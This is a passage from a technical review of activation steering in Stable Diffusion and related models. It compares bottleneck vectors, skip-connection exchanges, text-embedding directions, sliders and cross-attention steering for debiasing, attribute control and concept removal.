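The module computes a term using two learned matrices with a nonlinearity $\phi$ between them, then adds it to the skip features. Asyrp's network $f_t$ does much the same at the bottleneck, but it also takes the step number as input.

The table shows results after training on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. LoRA, a common alternative, adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers.

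| Method | FID | Trained weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untrained | 15.48 | – | – |
| All weights fine-tuned | 14.15 | 860 million | 53 GB |
| LoRA | 13.96 | 24 million | 61 GB |
| Modules on the skip connections | 13.82 | 20 million | 29 GB |

The modules matched full fine-tuning while training only 2.3 per cent as many weights. Training them takes about half the memory because gradients don't have to pass back through the encoder. The differences in FID between the trained versions are small, so the savings are the more convincing advantage.

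Modules on two of the twelve skip connections achieved 62 per cent of the full improvement in FID, with a score of 14.45. Modules on five achieved 92 per cent, with a score of 13.96. Jiang and colleagues also trained the modules to produce styles such as watercolour and anime, using 30 example pictures for each style. Another version of the modules takes an edge map or a body pose as input and makes the picture follow it.

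The skip connections can therefore carry changes of style and layout that are often hard to make with a vector at the bottleneck. But the modules compute a different term for every picture and were trained over many steps to do so, so we can't conclude that adding one fixed vector to the skip features would work.

A U-Net can also learn from the start of training to depend less on its skip connections. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained diffusion autoencoders, in which a separate encoder summarises an image as a few vectors and a U-Net reconstructs the image from them. Removing the skip connections made the summaries separate features such as colour and shape more cleanly, but it made the reconstructions substantially worse. They therefore kept the connections and gave each one a learnable gate that starts almost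 closed, so that early in training the U-Net has to rely on the summary and its own main path. They measured the quality of the summaries but didn't add vectors to the bottleneck, so it remains open whether such a model would be easier to steer there.

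## Does editing the bottleneck still work in Stable Diffusion?

Most of the evidence for steering at the bottleneck comes from models that generate only faces. The published results for Stable Diffusion seem to conflict. Schaerf and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two pictures in Stable Diffusion 2 and saw almost no change, but swapping two skip connections gave one picture the layout of the other. Other researchers have changed the gender, age and race of the people Stable Diffusion generates by adding vectors at the bottleneck.

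### Exchanging activations between two pictures

Schaerf and colleagues start two runs, one for picture A and one for picture B, from the same noise but with different prompts. Run A saves the chosen activations at every step, and run B then uses them in place of its own. The noise is either random or comes from DDIM inversion of one of the pictures. Schaerf and colleagues number the twelve skip connections outwards from the bottleneck, $l=1$ to $l=12$.

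| Activations taken from A | Effect on B |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Almost imperceptible |
| $l=1$ to 3 | Small |
| $l=4$ to 6 | Layout of A with the colours and textures of B |
| $l=7$ to 9 | Random distortions |
| $l=10$ to 12 | Similar to blending the pixels of A and B |

In one example, A showed an elephant on a savannah and B showed a zebra. Taking $l=4$ to 6 from A produced the elephant's silhouette with the zebra's stripes, on a savannah in B's colours.

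Most of this effect comes from $l=4$ and $l=5$. Exchanging $l=4$ alone transfers the structure of the foreground, and exchanging $l=5$ alone changes very little, but exchanging both determines the whole layout. Schaerf and colleagues measured this on a set of generated pictures using a structure distance, which compares how the parts of each picture relate to one another, as computed by a vision network. The distance from A was 0.033 with $l=4$ alone and 0.018 with both. They report no such measurement for the bottleneck, so the finding that it hardly matters is based on example pictures.

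Anyone repeating the experiment has to work out which layers $l=4$ and $l=5$ are, because the paper's descriptions differ. The abstract places them in the third encoder block, while the introduction calls them the second and third connections of the second group. By the numbering in the analysis, they are the first and second connections of that group. *SkipInject*, Schaerf's short summary of the same work, refers to the "third encoder-decoder block".

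The third encoder block from the image is at the same resolution as the second group from the bottleneck. The paper gives the size of $l=4$ as 1280 × 16 × 16, one level above the 8 × 8 bottleneck. A reader who takes "third" to mean the third group from the bottleneck would edit $l=7$ to 9, which only distorts the picture.

It is less clear whether the count starts at 0 or 1. In Diffusers, the software library that Schaerf and colleagues used, the first two connections of the group have 1,280 channels and come from the third encoder block. The last has 640 channels and comes from the end of the second block. So the abstract fits a count from 1, while the introduction fits a count from 0. The size of $l=4$ is the same either way, so it doesn't show which count is right.

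They also varied the steps at which they exchanged the skip connections. Leaving out the first 150 of 1,000 steps made little difference, and the last 150 only refined the picture. Between these limits, the first half of the steps determined the foreground and the second half determined the background. Starting the exchange after $t=850$ distorted the foreground, and ending it before it reached $t=150$ brought back B's own background.

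This order is surprising because a background covers a large area and should settle early by the coarse-to-fine account. B's prompt can still change the background after the exchange stops, possibly because it remains active throughout. Schaerf and colleagues measured the same trade-off. When they exchanged both connections only between $t=900$ and $t=400$, the CLIP similarity to B's prompt rose from 0.278 to 0.291, but the structure distance from A also rose, from 0.018 to 0.029.

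### Adding vectors that change who appears

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, learned vectors for the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using CLIP or labelled photographs. To find a vector for "female", they generated 1,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a woman". They then added noise to these images and had the frozen model predict it from the prompt "a photo of a person". The only thing they trained was a vector $c$, added to the bottleneck:

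$$c^*=\arg\min_c\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{+},t,y^{-},c)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_t^{+}$ is the noisy picture of a woman and $y^{-}$ is the prompt that leaves out her gender. The vector can reduce the error only by supplying information that the prompt lacks, so after 10,000 training steps it should represent "female". It has 1280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 entries. Li and colleagues add the same vector at every denoising step, without scaling it.

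To balance the genders in pictures of a profession, they add either the male or the female vector, with equal probability. They tested this on 36 professions, with 150 images each, and classified the images with CLIP. Their deviation ratio is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone belongs to one group. The table compares their method with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which alters the model's cross-attention weights for each profession.

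| Prompts | Unedited | UCE | Bottleneck vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" added | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" added | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

For gender, a ratio of 0.68 means that the larger group makes up 84 per cent of the people on average, and 0.17 means 58 or 59 per cent. The vectors came from prompts about a "person" but also worked on prompts about professions, even when the prompt included a biased word such as "successful".

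The averages don't show how poorly the method worked for some professions. Doctors went from 0.92 to an even split, but construction workers fell only from 1.00 to 0.80, which left 90 per cent of them the same gender. If all the images with the male vector showed men, only about one in five of those with the female vector showed women. Hairdressers (0.72), housekeepers (0.66) and nurses (0.62) also stayed far from balanced. A fixed vector at the bottleneck evidently does not reliably override a prompt that strongly implies a gender.

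Li and colleagues also used bottleneck vectors to reduce unsafe content. They generated five images for each of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce such content. Adding an "anti-sexual" and an "anti-violence" vector reduced the share of images flagged by detectors from 41 to 27 per cent. Other safety methods also worked better with the vectors. For example, with Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses guidance to steer away from unsafe concepts, the share fell from 20 to 16 per cent.

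They learned the "anti-sexual" vector from images generated with "sexual" as a negative prompt, an instruction to avoid the concept. On the sexual prompts, this vector lowered the share of images flagged from 37 to 22 per cent, while subtracting a vector for "sexual" lowered it only to 30 per cent. Modi and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in a face model, where adding and subtracting a degradation vector did not have opposite effects.

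Adding vectors for more kinds of unsafe content removed more of it but lowered image quality. Li and colleagues noticed that a large vector tends to make the image match its prompt less well. With only the two vectors, the damage was small. The FID on COCO rose from 14.1 to 16.0, and the CLIP score for agreement with the caption fell from 31.3 to 31.0.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead edit a few sparse features of the bottleneck. Their method, DiffLens, works in three stages:

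1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the bottleneck activations as 5,120 features and keeps only the largest few, setting the rest to zero. The same autoencoder serves all denoising steps.
2. A small classifier learns to read an attribute, such as gender, from the activations. Shi and colleagues then calculate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's answer and keep the features with the largest total over 1,000 images.
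3. During generation, they multiply these features by a factor $\beta$ and add only the resulting difference to the bottleneck:

$$h'=h+\sum_i(\beta-1)\,s_i f_i .$$

In this formula, $s_i$ is the current activity of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its direction in the bottleneck. With $\beta=1.5$, the edit adds half of what the feature already contributes. Shi and colleagues used factors of 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for old age and up to 5 for race.

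For the second stage, DiffLens uses integrated gradients. The contribution of a feature is its distance from a baseline value $s_i'$, multiplied by the average gradient of the classifier's output $F$ along the way from the baseline to the actual activations:

$$S_i=(s_i-s_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(s'+u(s-s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,du .$$

A single gradient could miss an influential feature if the classifier is almost certain, because small changes then no longer affect its output. The path includes points where the classifier is less certain.

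Tests in a face model show that the choice of features matters greatly. Without an edit, the fairness discrepancy for gender was 0.226. Editing the most active sparse features raised it to 0.303, whereas editing the most influential ones lowered it to 0.002. Shi and colleagues also applied their measure of influence to the bottleneck's original channels. This lowered the discrepancy to 0.072 but raised the FID from 33.4 to 41.7, compared with 31.9 for the full method. The sparse features therefore helped with both image quality and balance.

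A classifier can also pick up associations that users may not want to change. Shi and colleagues found features for short hair and moustaches among those for gender. A feature for turning the head to the side appeared under both age and gender, probably because the model often shows older men in that pose.

### Locating attributes that the prompt leaves open

Li et al. and Shi et al. chose the bottleneck in advance. Zaleska et al. instead searched Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the best place to steer. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and labelled each one with a classifier. For each of many layers, they averaged the activations over all positions and trained a probe to predict the picture's label from this average.

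The probes for gender were most accurate near the middle block, which contains the bottleneck. They were also more accurate on activations taken after self-attention than after cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues' explanation is that if the prompt doesn't mention gender, the choice has to come from the starting noise. Self-attention can then combine early hints from different parts of the picture, such as hairstyle and lipstick, into one consistent person.

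They checked this by steering the same transformer blocks after either kind of attention. For two groups, the fairness discrepancy is $\sqrt2\,\lvert p-0.5\rvert$, where $p$ is the share of one group.

| Attribute | Unedited | After cross-attention | After self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

For gender, these scores correspond to splits of about 90 to 10 without steering, 76 to 24 with steering after cross-attention, and 56 to 44 with steering after self-attention. The edited pictures had about the same CLIP similarity to the originals (0.863 and 0.856, respectively), so weaker steering after cross-attention probably doesn't explain the gap.

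Self-attention did not have the same advantage in fine-tuning. Training the self-attention layers gave better results than training the cross-attention layers for gender (0.463 against 0.535), but worse for age (0.770 against 0.681) and race (0.524 against 0.449). All six scores are within about 0.11 of the unedited model's. The benefit of self-attention is therefore well supported for adding a vector, but not for other ways of changing the model.

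The final method steers two to four self-attention layers per attribute. For gender, it steers one layer in the middle block and three in the 16 × 16 decoder block. That decoder block receives skip connections $l=4$ to 6, so the ones that carried the layout in Stable Diffusion 2 enter the network close to where the gender probes did well in version 1.5.

The next table compares the steering methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each entry gives the fairness discrepancy, with the FID in brackets. Zaleska and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from Shi and colleagues, who used four occupations: doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist.

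| Method | Where it acts | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 0.564 (120) | 0.752 (120) | 0.558 (120) |
| Li and colleagues | Bottleneck | 0.305 (129) | 0.052 (114) | 0.175 (128) |
| DiffLens | Bottleneck | 0.046 (113) | 0.049 (99) | 0.401 (120) |
| Zaleska and colleagues | 2 to 4 self-attention layers | 0.087 (122) | 0.133 (115) | 0.266 (117) |

Zaleska and colleagues' method doesn't have the lowest discrepancy for any of the three attributes, although they describe their results as state of the art. DiffLens is better for gender and age, and Li and colleagues' vectors are better for race. The average discrepancies are close, at 0.162 for Zaleska and colleagues, 0.165 for DiffLens and 0.177 for Li and colleagues. Zaleska and colleagues' claim to the best overall balance is more defensible, because their method has no very poor score and its pictures match the prompts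 slightly better than those of the two bottleneck methods.

DiffLens also has the lower FID for gender and age. The FID compares the generated faces with photographs from FFHQ, so a more varied mix of ages could lower it even if individual pictures look no better.

The weak gender score of Li and colleagues' vectors seems to come largely from the choice of occupations. In their own experiment, which didn't include firefighters, the deviation ratio was 0.00 for doctors, 0.62 for nurses and 0.64 for receptionists, an average of 0.42. This converts to a fairness discrepancy of $0.42/\sqrt2$, or 0.30, close to the 0.305 in the table. The gap between the methods might be smaller on a broader set of occupations.

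Two bottleneck methods can therefore compete with one that searches the whole network for suitable layers. However, all three methods change people in portraits, so they provide little evidence about whether a bottleneck vector could rearrange a scene.

### The version of Stable Diffusion matters

Schaerf and colleagues provide the best explanation of the conflict. They repeated the exchange in other versions of Stable Diffusion and reported the results in the supplement to the first version of their paper. In versions 2, 2.1 and the faster 2.1 Turbo, the content passed almost entirely through $l=4$ to 6. In versions 1.4 and 1.5, the bottleneck had a much larger effect. It carried the content of the foreground, while $l=4$ to 6 carried the content of the background.

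Li and colleagues and Tinaz and colleagues both steered version 1.4, while Zaleska and colleagues steered version 1.5. Their successes are therefore compatible with the failed exchange in version 2. None of these studies added vectors to the bottleneck of version 2, so steering may be much harder there.

A side result from Shi and colleagues also shows that the bottleneck can affect the image in Stable Diffusion. When they replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, most of the picture stayed the same, but the background sometimes changed, so even small errors at the bottleneck can change the background. DiffLens avoids this by adding only the difference that the edit makes.

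It's unclear why the versions differ. Schaerf and colleagues suspect the text encoder, since most of the U-Net's architecture stayed the same. Version 1 uses OpenAI's CLIP, and version 2 uses OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on public data. But the text encoder isn't the only difference, because the developers of version 2 also filtered its training images, as Li and colleagues mention. In the larger SDXL, which uses both text encoders, the bottleneck determines the orientation and structure of the foreground, as it does in version 1.

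Another study of the SDXL family, *One-Step is Enough* (2024), found a much smaller role for the middle of the network. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues used SDXL Turbo, a version that needs only one to four denoising steps. They trained sparse autoencoders on what four of its eleven transformer blocks add to the image features. One of these blocks is at the bottleneck, one is in the encoder and two are in the decoder.

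To compare the blocks, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny instead of a pig. A segmentation network outlined the two animals. They then added features from inside the first outline to the second run and subtracted some of the second animal's features, which produced an animal with traits of both. They did this for nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 pairs for each.

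| Block | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Encoder (down.2.1) | Overall composition |
| Bottleneck (mid.0) | Unclear, perhaps more abstract information |
| First decoder block (up.0.0) | Objects and local details |
| Second decoder block (up.0.1) | Colour, material, background and style |

The evidence for the decoder blocks is fairly good, because their features dominated different kinds of edit. It also agrees with Lim and colleagues, who found that the decoder blocks mainly handle colour and content, and the skip connections mainly handle edges. When they began adjusting the decoder blocks 60 to 70 per cent of the way through denoising, brightness changed most, while later adjustments mainly changed the tone.

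The evidence against the bottleneck is weaker. Surkov and colleagues' procedure selected few features from mid.0, but it ranks features by how active they are, not by how much they change the picture. It also selected few features from the encoder block, even though editing that block by hand had strong effects. The two pictures in each pair probably have much the same composition, so features for composition would rarely stand out.

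Surkov and colleagues also say that interventions at mid.0 are less effective, which is more direct evidence. Their result is compatible with the exchange in SDXL because they edit only what one transformer block adds at the bottleneck, whereas Schaerf and colleagues replace everything there, including what the encoder delivered. The block's contribution may matter little even if the bottleneck activations as a whole matter a great deal.

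(Plain activation steering did well in this comparison. Adding one animal's complete activations and subtracting the other's was highly effective, although sparse features gave a better trade-off for every kind of edit except deleting an object.)

Zaleska and colleagues tested whether steering fewer layers of SDXL does less damage. They ranked the 70 self-attention layers by probe accuracy and steered 100 pictures towards Barack Obama. The prompt, "a photo of the USA president", usually produces Donald Trump, Obama or Joe Biden.

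| Layers steered | Pictures classified as Obama | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20 | 83% | 0.893 |
| Random 20 | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering the best 20 layers achieved most of the effect of steering all 70 and changed the pictures less. Steering random layers preserved the originals best, contrary to the table's caption, but was much less successful. The 51 per cent may include many pictures that already showed Obama without steering, so a count of those would help. The test also doesn't isolate the bottleneck, because it steers 20 layers at once. Wu and Summa's work has the same problem, because they steer the middle and decoder blocks together.

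### Other differences between exchanging and steering

The version of the model may not explain everything. Exchanging the bottleneck is itself a kind of activation addition, because

$$h_A=h_B+1\cdot(h_A-h_B).$$

The exchange adds the difference between the two pictures' activations at a strength of 1. It therefore tests only one vector at one strength for each pair of pictures, whereas researchers can choose both the direction and the strength in a steering study.

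A larger strength could produce an effect that the exchange misses. Tinaz and colleagues, for instance, used a strength of 4,000 to move objects in the early stage. Li and colleagues saw pictures drift from their prompts when the vector was large, so length clearly matters in version 1.4. But DiffLens changes gender by adding only 40 to 50 per cent of a feature's existing contribution, so a successful edit doesn't always require extreme activations. (Shi and colleagues focus on $P_t$, as Asyrp does, and this rule makes a small vector act more strongly.)

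The direction of a change to the bottleneck could matter as much as its length. Suppose the decoder responds strongly to one of 100 perpendicular directions in the bottleneck and hardly at all to the others. If the difference between two pictures' bottleneck activations is spread evenly over all 100, only a tenth of its length lies along the sensitive direction. A learned vector of the same length could lie entirely along that direction and have ten times the effect. So exchanging activations between pictures could fail in a model where adding a well-chosen vector works.

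Guidance can also multiply the effect of an edit. At the usual $s=7.5$, an edit made only in the pass with the prompt moves the combined prediction 7.5 times as far as the same edit made in both passes. Zaleska and colleagues add their vectors only in the pass with the prompt. In ordinary SDXL, Surkov and colleagues add a feature in that pass and subtract it in the other, because they found that adding it in both weakens the effect. If the subtraction shifts the output by the opposite amount, the effect is multiplied by $2s-1$, or 14 at the same setting. An exchange made in both passes would lose most of this amplification if it changed the two outputs in the same way.

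In version 1.4, the bottleneck can affect layout as well as attributes. Tinaz and colleagues moved objects by steering there, and Li and colleagues changed the layout by accident when they learned vectors from CelebA photographs, in which the face is nearly always in the centre. The vectors added the intended smile or glasses but also carried over the face's centred position, which changed the pictures more than intended. Attributes and layout are therefore not cleanly divided between the bottleneck and the skip connections, even though exchanging bottlenecks between faces changed gender and left the background alone.

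### An experiment that would decide

The most useful experiment would run both exchanges and additions in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, with the same prompts and the same guidance rule. Half of the picture pairs would differ in an attribute, such as a male and a female doctor, and half would differ in layout, such as a dog on the left and a dog on the right.

For each attribute or layout change, the experimenter would compute the mean difference between the two groups at the bottleneck and learn a second vector by Li and colleagues' method. They would then add each vector at the same set of lengths, from a quarter to eight times the typical difference between two pictures, with random vectors of equal length as a control. The main explanations lead to different predictions.

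| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Model version | Both vectors work at typical lengths in 1.5 but not in 2.1 |
| Length | Both vectors fail at typical lengths and work at larger ones |
| Direction | The learned vector works at a length where the mean difference fails |
| Kind of change | Attributes change at typical lengths, but layout does not |

A classifier could score the attributes and an object detector the layout, while the structure distance would measure how much else had changed. Repeating the additions at $l=4$ and $l=5$ would test whether a fixed vector can use the route that carried the layout in version 2. If the learned vector worked at the bottleneck in version 1.5 but failed there in 2.1, at every vector length that leaves the picture intact, that would be strong evidence that the newer model makes little use of its bottleneck. If it worked in both, the vectors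 used in the failed exchange would be a more likely reason for the failure than the layer.

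## How does steering compare with changing the prompt or its embedding?

In a text-to-image model, a user can add a smile by writing "smiling" in the prompt. A steering vector is worth the extra work only if it does something the word doesn't, such as controlling the width of the smile or leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

Changing a word in the prompt affects the U-Net in more places than adding a vector at the bottleneck. The text encoder runs once per picture, and every cross-attention layer uses its output, the text embedding, at every denoising step. SDXL has 70 such layers, so over 50 steps a changed word enters the computation 3,500 times. A vector added at the bottleneck enters it 50 times, always at the same place, and needs no text.

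Changing the prompt also avoids the mismatch between bottleneck and skip features that steering the bottleneck can cause. New words act on the encoder's cross-attention layers too, so they change both sets of features in the same denoising step. But changing so many layers can alter anything in the picture, including the layout.

Prompts also give only coarse control. Baumann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* that no series of phrases leads smoothly from "person" to "old person". Models often ignore some of the attributes when a prompt lists several.

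### Reusing the attention maps

Prompt-to-Prompt (Hertz et al., 2022) keeps an image's layout when the prompt changes by reusing the attention weights that link positions in the image to words.

1. Generate a picture from the original prompt and save the attention weights of every cross-attention layer at every step.
2. Start again from the same noise with the new prompt. For the words that both prompts share, replace the new attention weights with the saved ones, but keep the new values.
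3. Stop replacing them after a chosen step, so that shapes can adapt to the new words.
4. To strengthen or weaken a word, multiply its attention weights by a number.

The last step works poorly as a strength control. When Baumann and colleagues inserted "old" into the prompt "a photo of a beautiful man", the man became old. Changing the weight of "old" then made him only slightly older or younger, and never led smoothly back to the original picture.

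They attribute this to CLIP's text encoder, which processes the prompt from left to right and so mixes "old" into the vector for "man". Reducing the weight of "old" leaves the age information in that vector.

### Directions in the text embedding

If the noun's vector carries the attribute, one can edit that vector directly. Baumann and colleagues encode pairs such as "an old person" and "a young person", subtract the two vectors for "person", and average over many pairs. The result $\Delta e$ is a direction, and they add it to the noun in a new prompt:

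$$e'_{\text{noun}}=e_{\text{noun}}+\alpha\,\Delta e .$$

This is activation addition in the text embedding. In SDXL the direction has 2,048 numbers. Adding it takes no extra computation during generation, and $\alpha$ can take any value. It can also target one person in a picture of a man and a woman, since adding the age direction to the embedding of "man" ages mainly the man. Doing the same with a bottleneck vector would require knowing where in the picture the man will appear.

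The simple difference has side effects, though. For example, a direction for the price of a vehicle also turned the car round. The method also works only for attributes that a phrase before the noun can express, because the encoder's output at the noun doesn't depend on later words.

Baumann and colleagues therefore also learn directions with the help of the diffusion model:

1. Generate a picture from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a person" and add noise up to a random step.
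2. Run the network on this noisy picture with the neutral prompt, with "old" added, and with "young" added. This gives three predicted clean images, $P$, $P_+$ and $P_-$.
3. Draw a random strength $\alpha$ between −5 and 5 and compute the target $P+\alpha(P_+-P_-)$.
4. Adjust $\Delta e$ so that the neutral prompt with $\alpha\Delta e$ added produces this target.

In a comparison of the two kinds of direction on 100 pictures per attribute at each strength, the learned directions changed the rest of the picture less for the same change in CLIP similarity, mainly when $\alpha$ was negative.

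Some side effects remain because the model itself associates things with one another. When Baumann and colleagues made a woman on a sofa older, the sofa and the plants behind her changed too. Leaving the first 10 of 50 steps unedited reduced these side effects considerably without increasing the generation time, which fits the evidence that early steps determine the layout. Adding Prompt-to-Prompt reduced them further but doubled the generation time.

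Later methods find such directions with less computation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) uses a language model to pick out the relevant words and takes the mean difference between their vectors as the direction, which requires no training. *Text Slider* (Chiu, Fang and Chen, 2025) instead trains small weight changes inside the text encoder. These move the embedding of "person" along the difference between "old person" and "young person", averaged over attributes such as gender that the edit should preserve. Training never runs the diffusion model, so the weight changes work in any model with the same text encoder.

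### Storing the same difference elsewhere

The target in Baumann and colleagues' third step has a close relative in several other methods. In terms of the predicted noise, it is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)+\eta\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_+)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_-)\right],$$

where $c$ is the neutral prompt, $c_+$ and $c_-$ name the two opposites, and $\eta$ is the strength. Concept Sliders, which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, store this difference in the weights. They train a LoRA adapter so that the network produces the target from the neutral prompt alone. Each adapted weight matrix becomes $W+\alpha BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are small trained matrices, and the user sets $\alpha$ when generating.

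*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. It uses only the neutral prompt for the first few steps, then computes the formula at every remaining step, which takes three predictions each time. Generating a picture took 9.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 for Concept Sliders.

Semantic guidance (SEGA), from Brack and colleagues in 2023, also edits the predicted noise, but tries to keep the edit local. At each step, it works as follows:

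1. Predict the noise with an edit phrase such as "smiling", and subtract the prediction for the empty prompt.
2. Keep only the entries where this difference is largest, and set the others to zero.
3. Multiply the result by a strength and add it to the usual guided prediction, or subtract it to remove the concept.

SEGA begins after a few warm-up steps, and every further edit phrase costs another pass of the network.

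One could train a bottleneck vector on the same target as a text direction and a Concept Slider. Comparing the three would then isolate the effect of where the edit takes place. Li and colleagues trained similar bottleneck vectors for gender, but they used the actual noise in pictures of women as the target rather than a difference between two predictions.

### Which text-side method gives the finest control?

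Ezra and colleagues compared five methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten concepts, with 100 sets of pictures for each. Their "range" is how much CLIP similarity to the two opposite phrases changes from one end of the slider to the other. Prompt Sliders, a 2024 method by Sridhar and Vasconcelos, learns directions in the text embedding.

| Method | Range (higher is better) | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
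|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Prompt Sliders | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| Difference in the text embedding | 0.93 | 0.019 |
| Concept Sliders | 2.54 | 0.062 |
| FreeSliders | 2.85 | 0.018 |

The spread for the top two methods is about 0.8, so FreeSliders' lead in range could be due to chance. Its smaller effect on the rest of the picture is a more convincing advantage. The test probably disadvantages Prompt-to-Prompt, which was never meant for sliding between opposites.

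Text directions look weak by these scores, but Chiu and colleagues got a different result in SDXL. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of four attributes: age, smiling, curly hair and chubbiness. The table shows their scores averaged over the four attributes. "Gain" is the rise in CLIP similarity to the target phrase.

| Method | SDXL: gain | SDXL: LPIPS | SD 1.5: gain | SD 1.5: LPIPS | Training for SDXL |
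|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.91 | 0.029 | 1.76 | 0.079 | 54 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, learned | 1.65 | 0.032 | 0.65 | 0.021 | 7.3 hours |
| Text Slider | 2.33 | 0.040 | 1.83 | 0.054 | 9 minutes |

Baumann and colleagues' directions did better than Concept Sliders in SDXL but worse in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Chiu and colleagues list the same training time and memory for these directions in both models, so they probably learned the directions once, in SDXL, and reused them in version 1.5, which would put the directions at a disadvantage there. Text Slider's average in version 1.5 comes mostly from smiles, where it gained 5.2. Concept Sliders did better for age and curly hair.

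The comparison used a single strength per method, so a higher gain may just mean a stronger setting. Dividing the gain by the LPIPS is a crude correction, but it ranks the methods in the same order in both models: Text Slider, then Baumann and colleagues, then Concept Sliders. The 7.3 hours of training could probably be shortened, because Baumann and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps but found most directions close to their final form after five.

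Being able to adjust the strength continuously doesn't guarantee that the picture changes smoothly. Ezra and colleagues found that equal steps in $\eta$ often produce unequal changes in the picture, and that the strength at which the picture stops changing differs between concepts. They correct this by generating test pictures at 13 strengths, finding where the concept saturates, and fitting a curve that spaces the changes evenly. The correction raised the scores of every method they tested, but it requires 390 extra pictures per concept. Bottleneck vectors may well need a similar correction.

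(Newer sliders control editors that follow written instructions. *SliderEdit* (2025) criticises earlier sliders for needing separate training for each attribute and for getting worse with several edits at once. It trains shared weights that weaken any instruction by a chosen amount. *SliderEdit++* (2026) tries to make such sliders smoother and more independent of one another.)

### Vectors at the cross-attention outputs

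CASteer lies between editing the text and steering the bottleneck. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, change what the cross-attention layers put out, where information from the prompt has just reached the image features. They use it mainly to remove concepts:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird), and generate both pictures from the same noise.
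2. For each cross-attention layer and step, average the outputs over all positions. Subtract the average without the concept from the average with it, and scale the result to length 1. This is the vector $v$.
3. When generating, measure at each position how far the output $h$ points along $v$, and subtract a multiple of that amount:

$$h'=h-\beta\,\langle v,h\rangle\,v .$$

With $v=(1,0)$ and $h=(3,4)$, setting $\beta=1$ gives $(0,4)$, which removes the concept's component. Gaintseva and colleagues use $\beta=2$, which gives $(-3,4)$. This reverses the component but keeps the length of $h$ at 5, so it avoids the change in length that causes problems at the bottleneck. An optional rule leaves a position unchanged if its output already points away from the concept.

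(The vector must have length 1 for this to hold. The paper's formula divides by the squared length, which looks like a misprint.)

Ordinary activation addition, which uses the same strength everywhere, did much worse than the proportional rule. On Snoopy prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, subtracting the vector at a constant strength of 2 lowered the pictures' CLIP similarity to "Snoopy" only from 78.5 to 72.7, while the proportional rule lowered it to 45.8. In a test with a vector for nudity, constant strength raised the FID on ordinary captions from 14.0 to 55.3, while the proportional rule gave 13.3. A constant strength is too weak where the concept is strong and damages positions where it is absent. Gaintseva and colleagues do use a constant strength to add a concept, but they show only example pictures.

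Fifty prompt pairs were enough to compute the vectors for Snoopy. Computing the vectors took seven minutes with SDXL Turbo, and the same vectors also worked in ordinary SDXL. Vectors computed only at the first denoising step worked when applied at every step. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, these first-step vectors reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 646 to 10. Vectors computed at every step reduced it to 7.

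If each layer uses one vector for all steps and the optional rule is off, steering adds no computation during generation. The last operation in SDXL's cross-attention blocks is multiplication by a matrix $W$, so replacing $W$ with $(I-\beta vv^\top)W$ before generation is equivalent to steering the activations.

When Gaintseva and colleagues tried to remove anger from a portrait in SDXL, editing any single cross-attention layer had almost no effect, presumably because the other layers kept supplying the concept from the prompt. Steering only the last 36 layers removed Van Gogh's style completely but left more of Snoopy than steering all the cross-attention layers (57.2 against 48.7). They also report that steering outside the cross-attention layers ruined the pictures. Zaleska and colleagues did steer self-attention successfully, perhaps because they edited only two to four layers and left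 the early steps alone.

### Can cross-attention vectors do more than text directions?

Gaintseva and colleagues offer a proof that the best small edit to the cross-attention outputs is at least as good as the best text-embedding edit that changes the outputs by the same amount. Near a given text embedding, a small change $\Delta e$ changes the outputs by about $G\Delta e$, where $G$ is the matrix of derivatives. Editing the outputs directly can produce the same change, but most changes to the outputs don't correspond to any $\Delta e$. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, while the outputs have about 11.6 million at each step.

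The proof doesn't cover CASteer, though. It assumes that every number in the outputs can change freely, but CASteer uses the same vector at every position in a layer. In version 1.4, that makes 12,480 numbers per step, fewer than the text embedding has. A text edit also affects each position differently, because positions draw on different words, so each method can make changes that the other can't. A larger set of possible edits includes more that ruin the picture, and the proof doesn't show how to find a good one.

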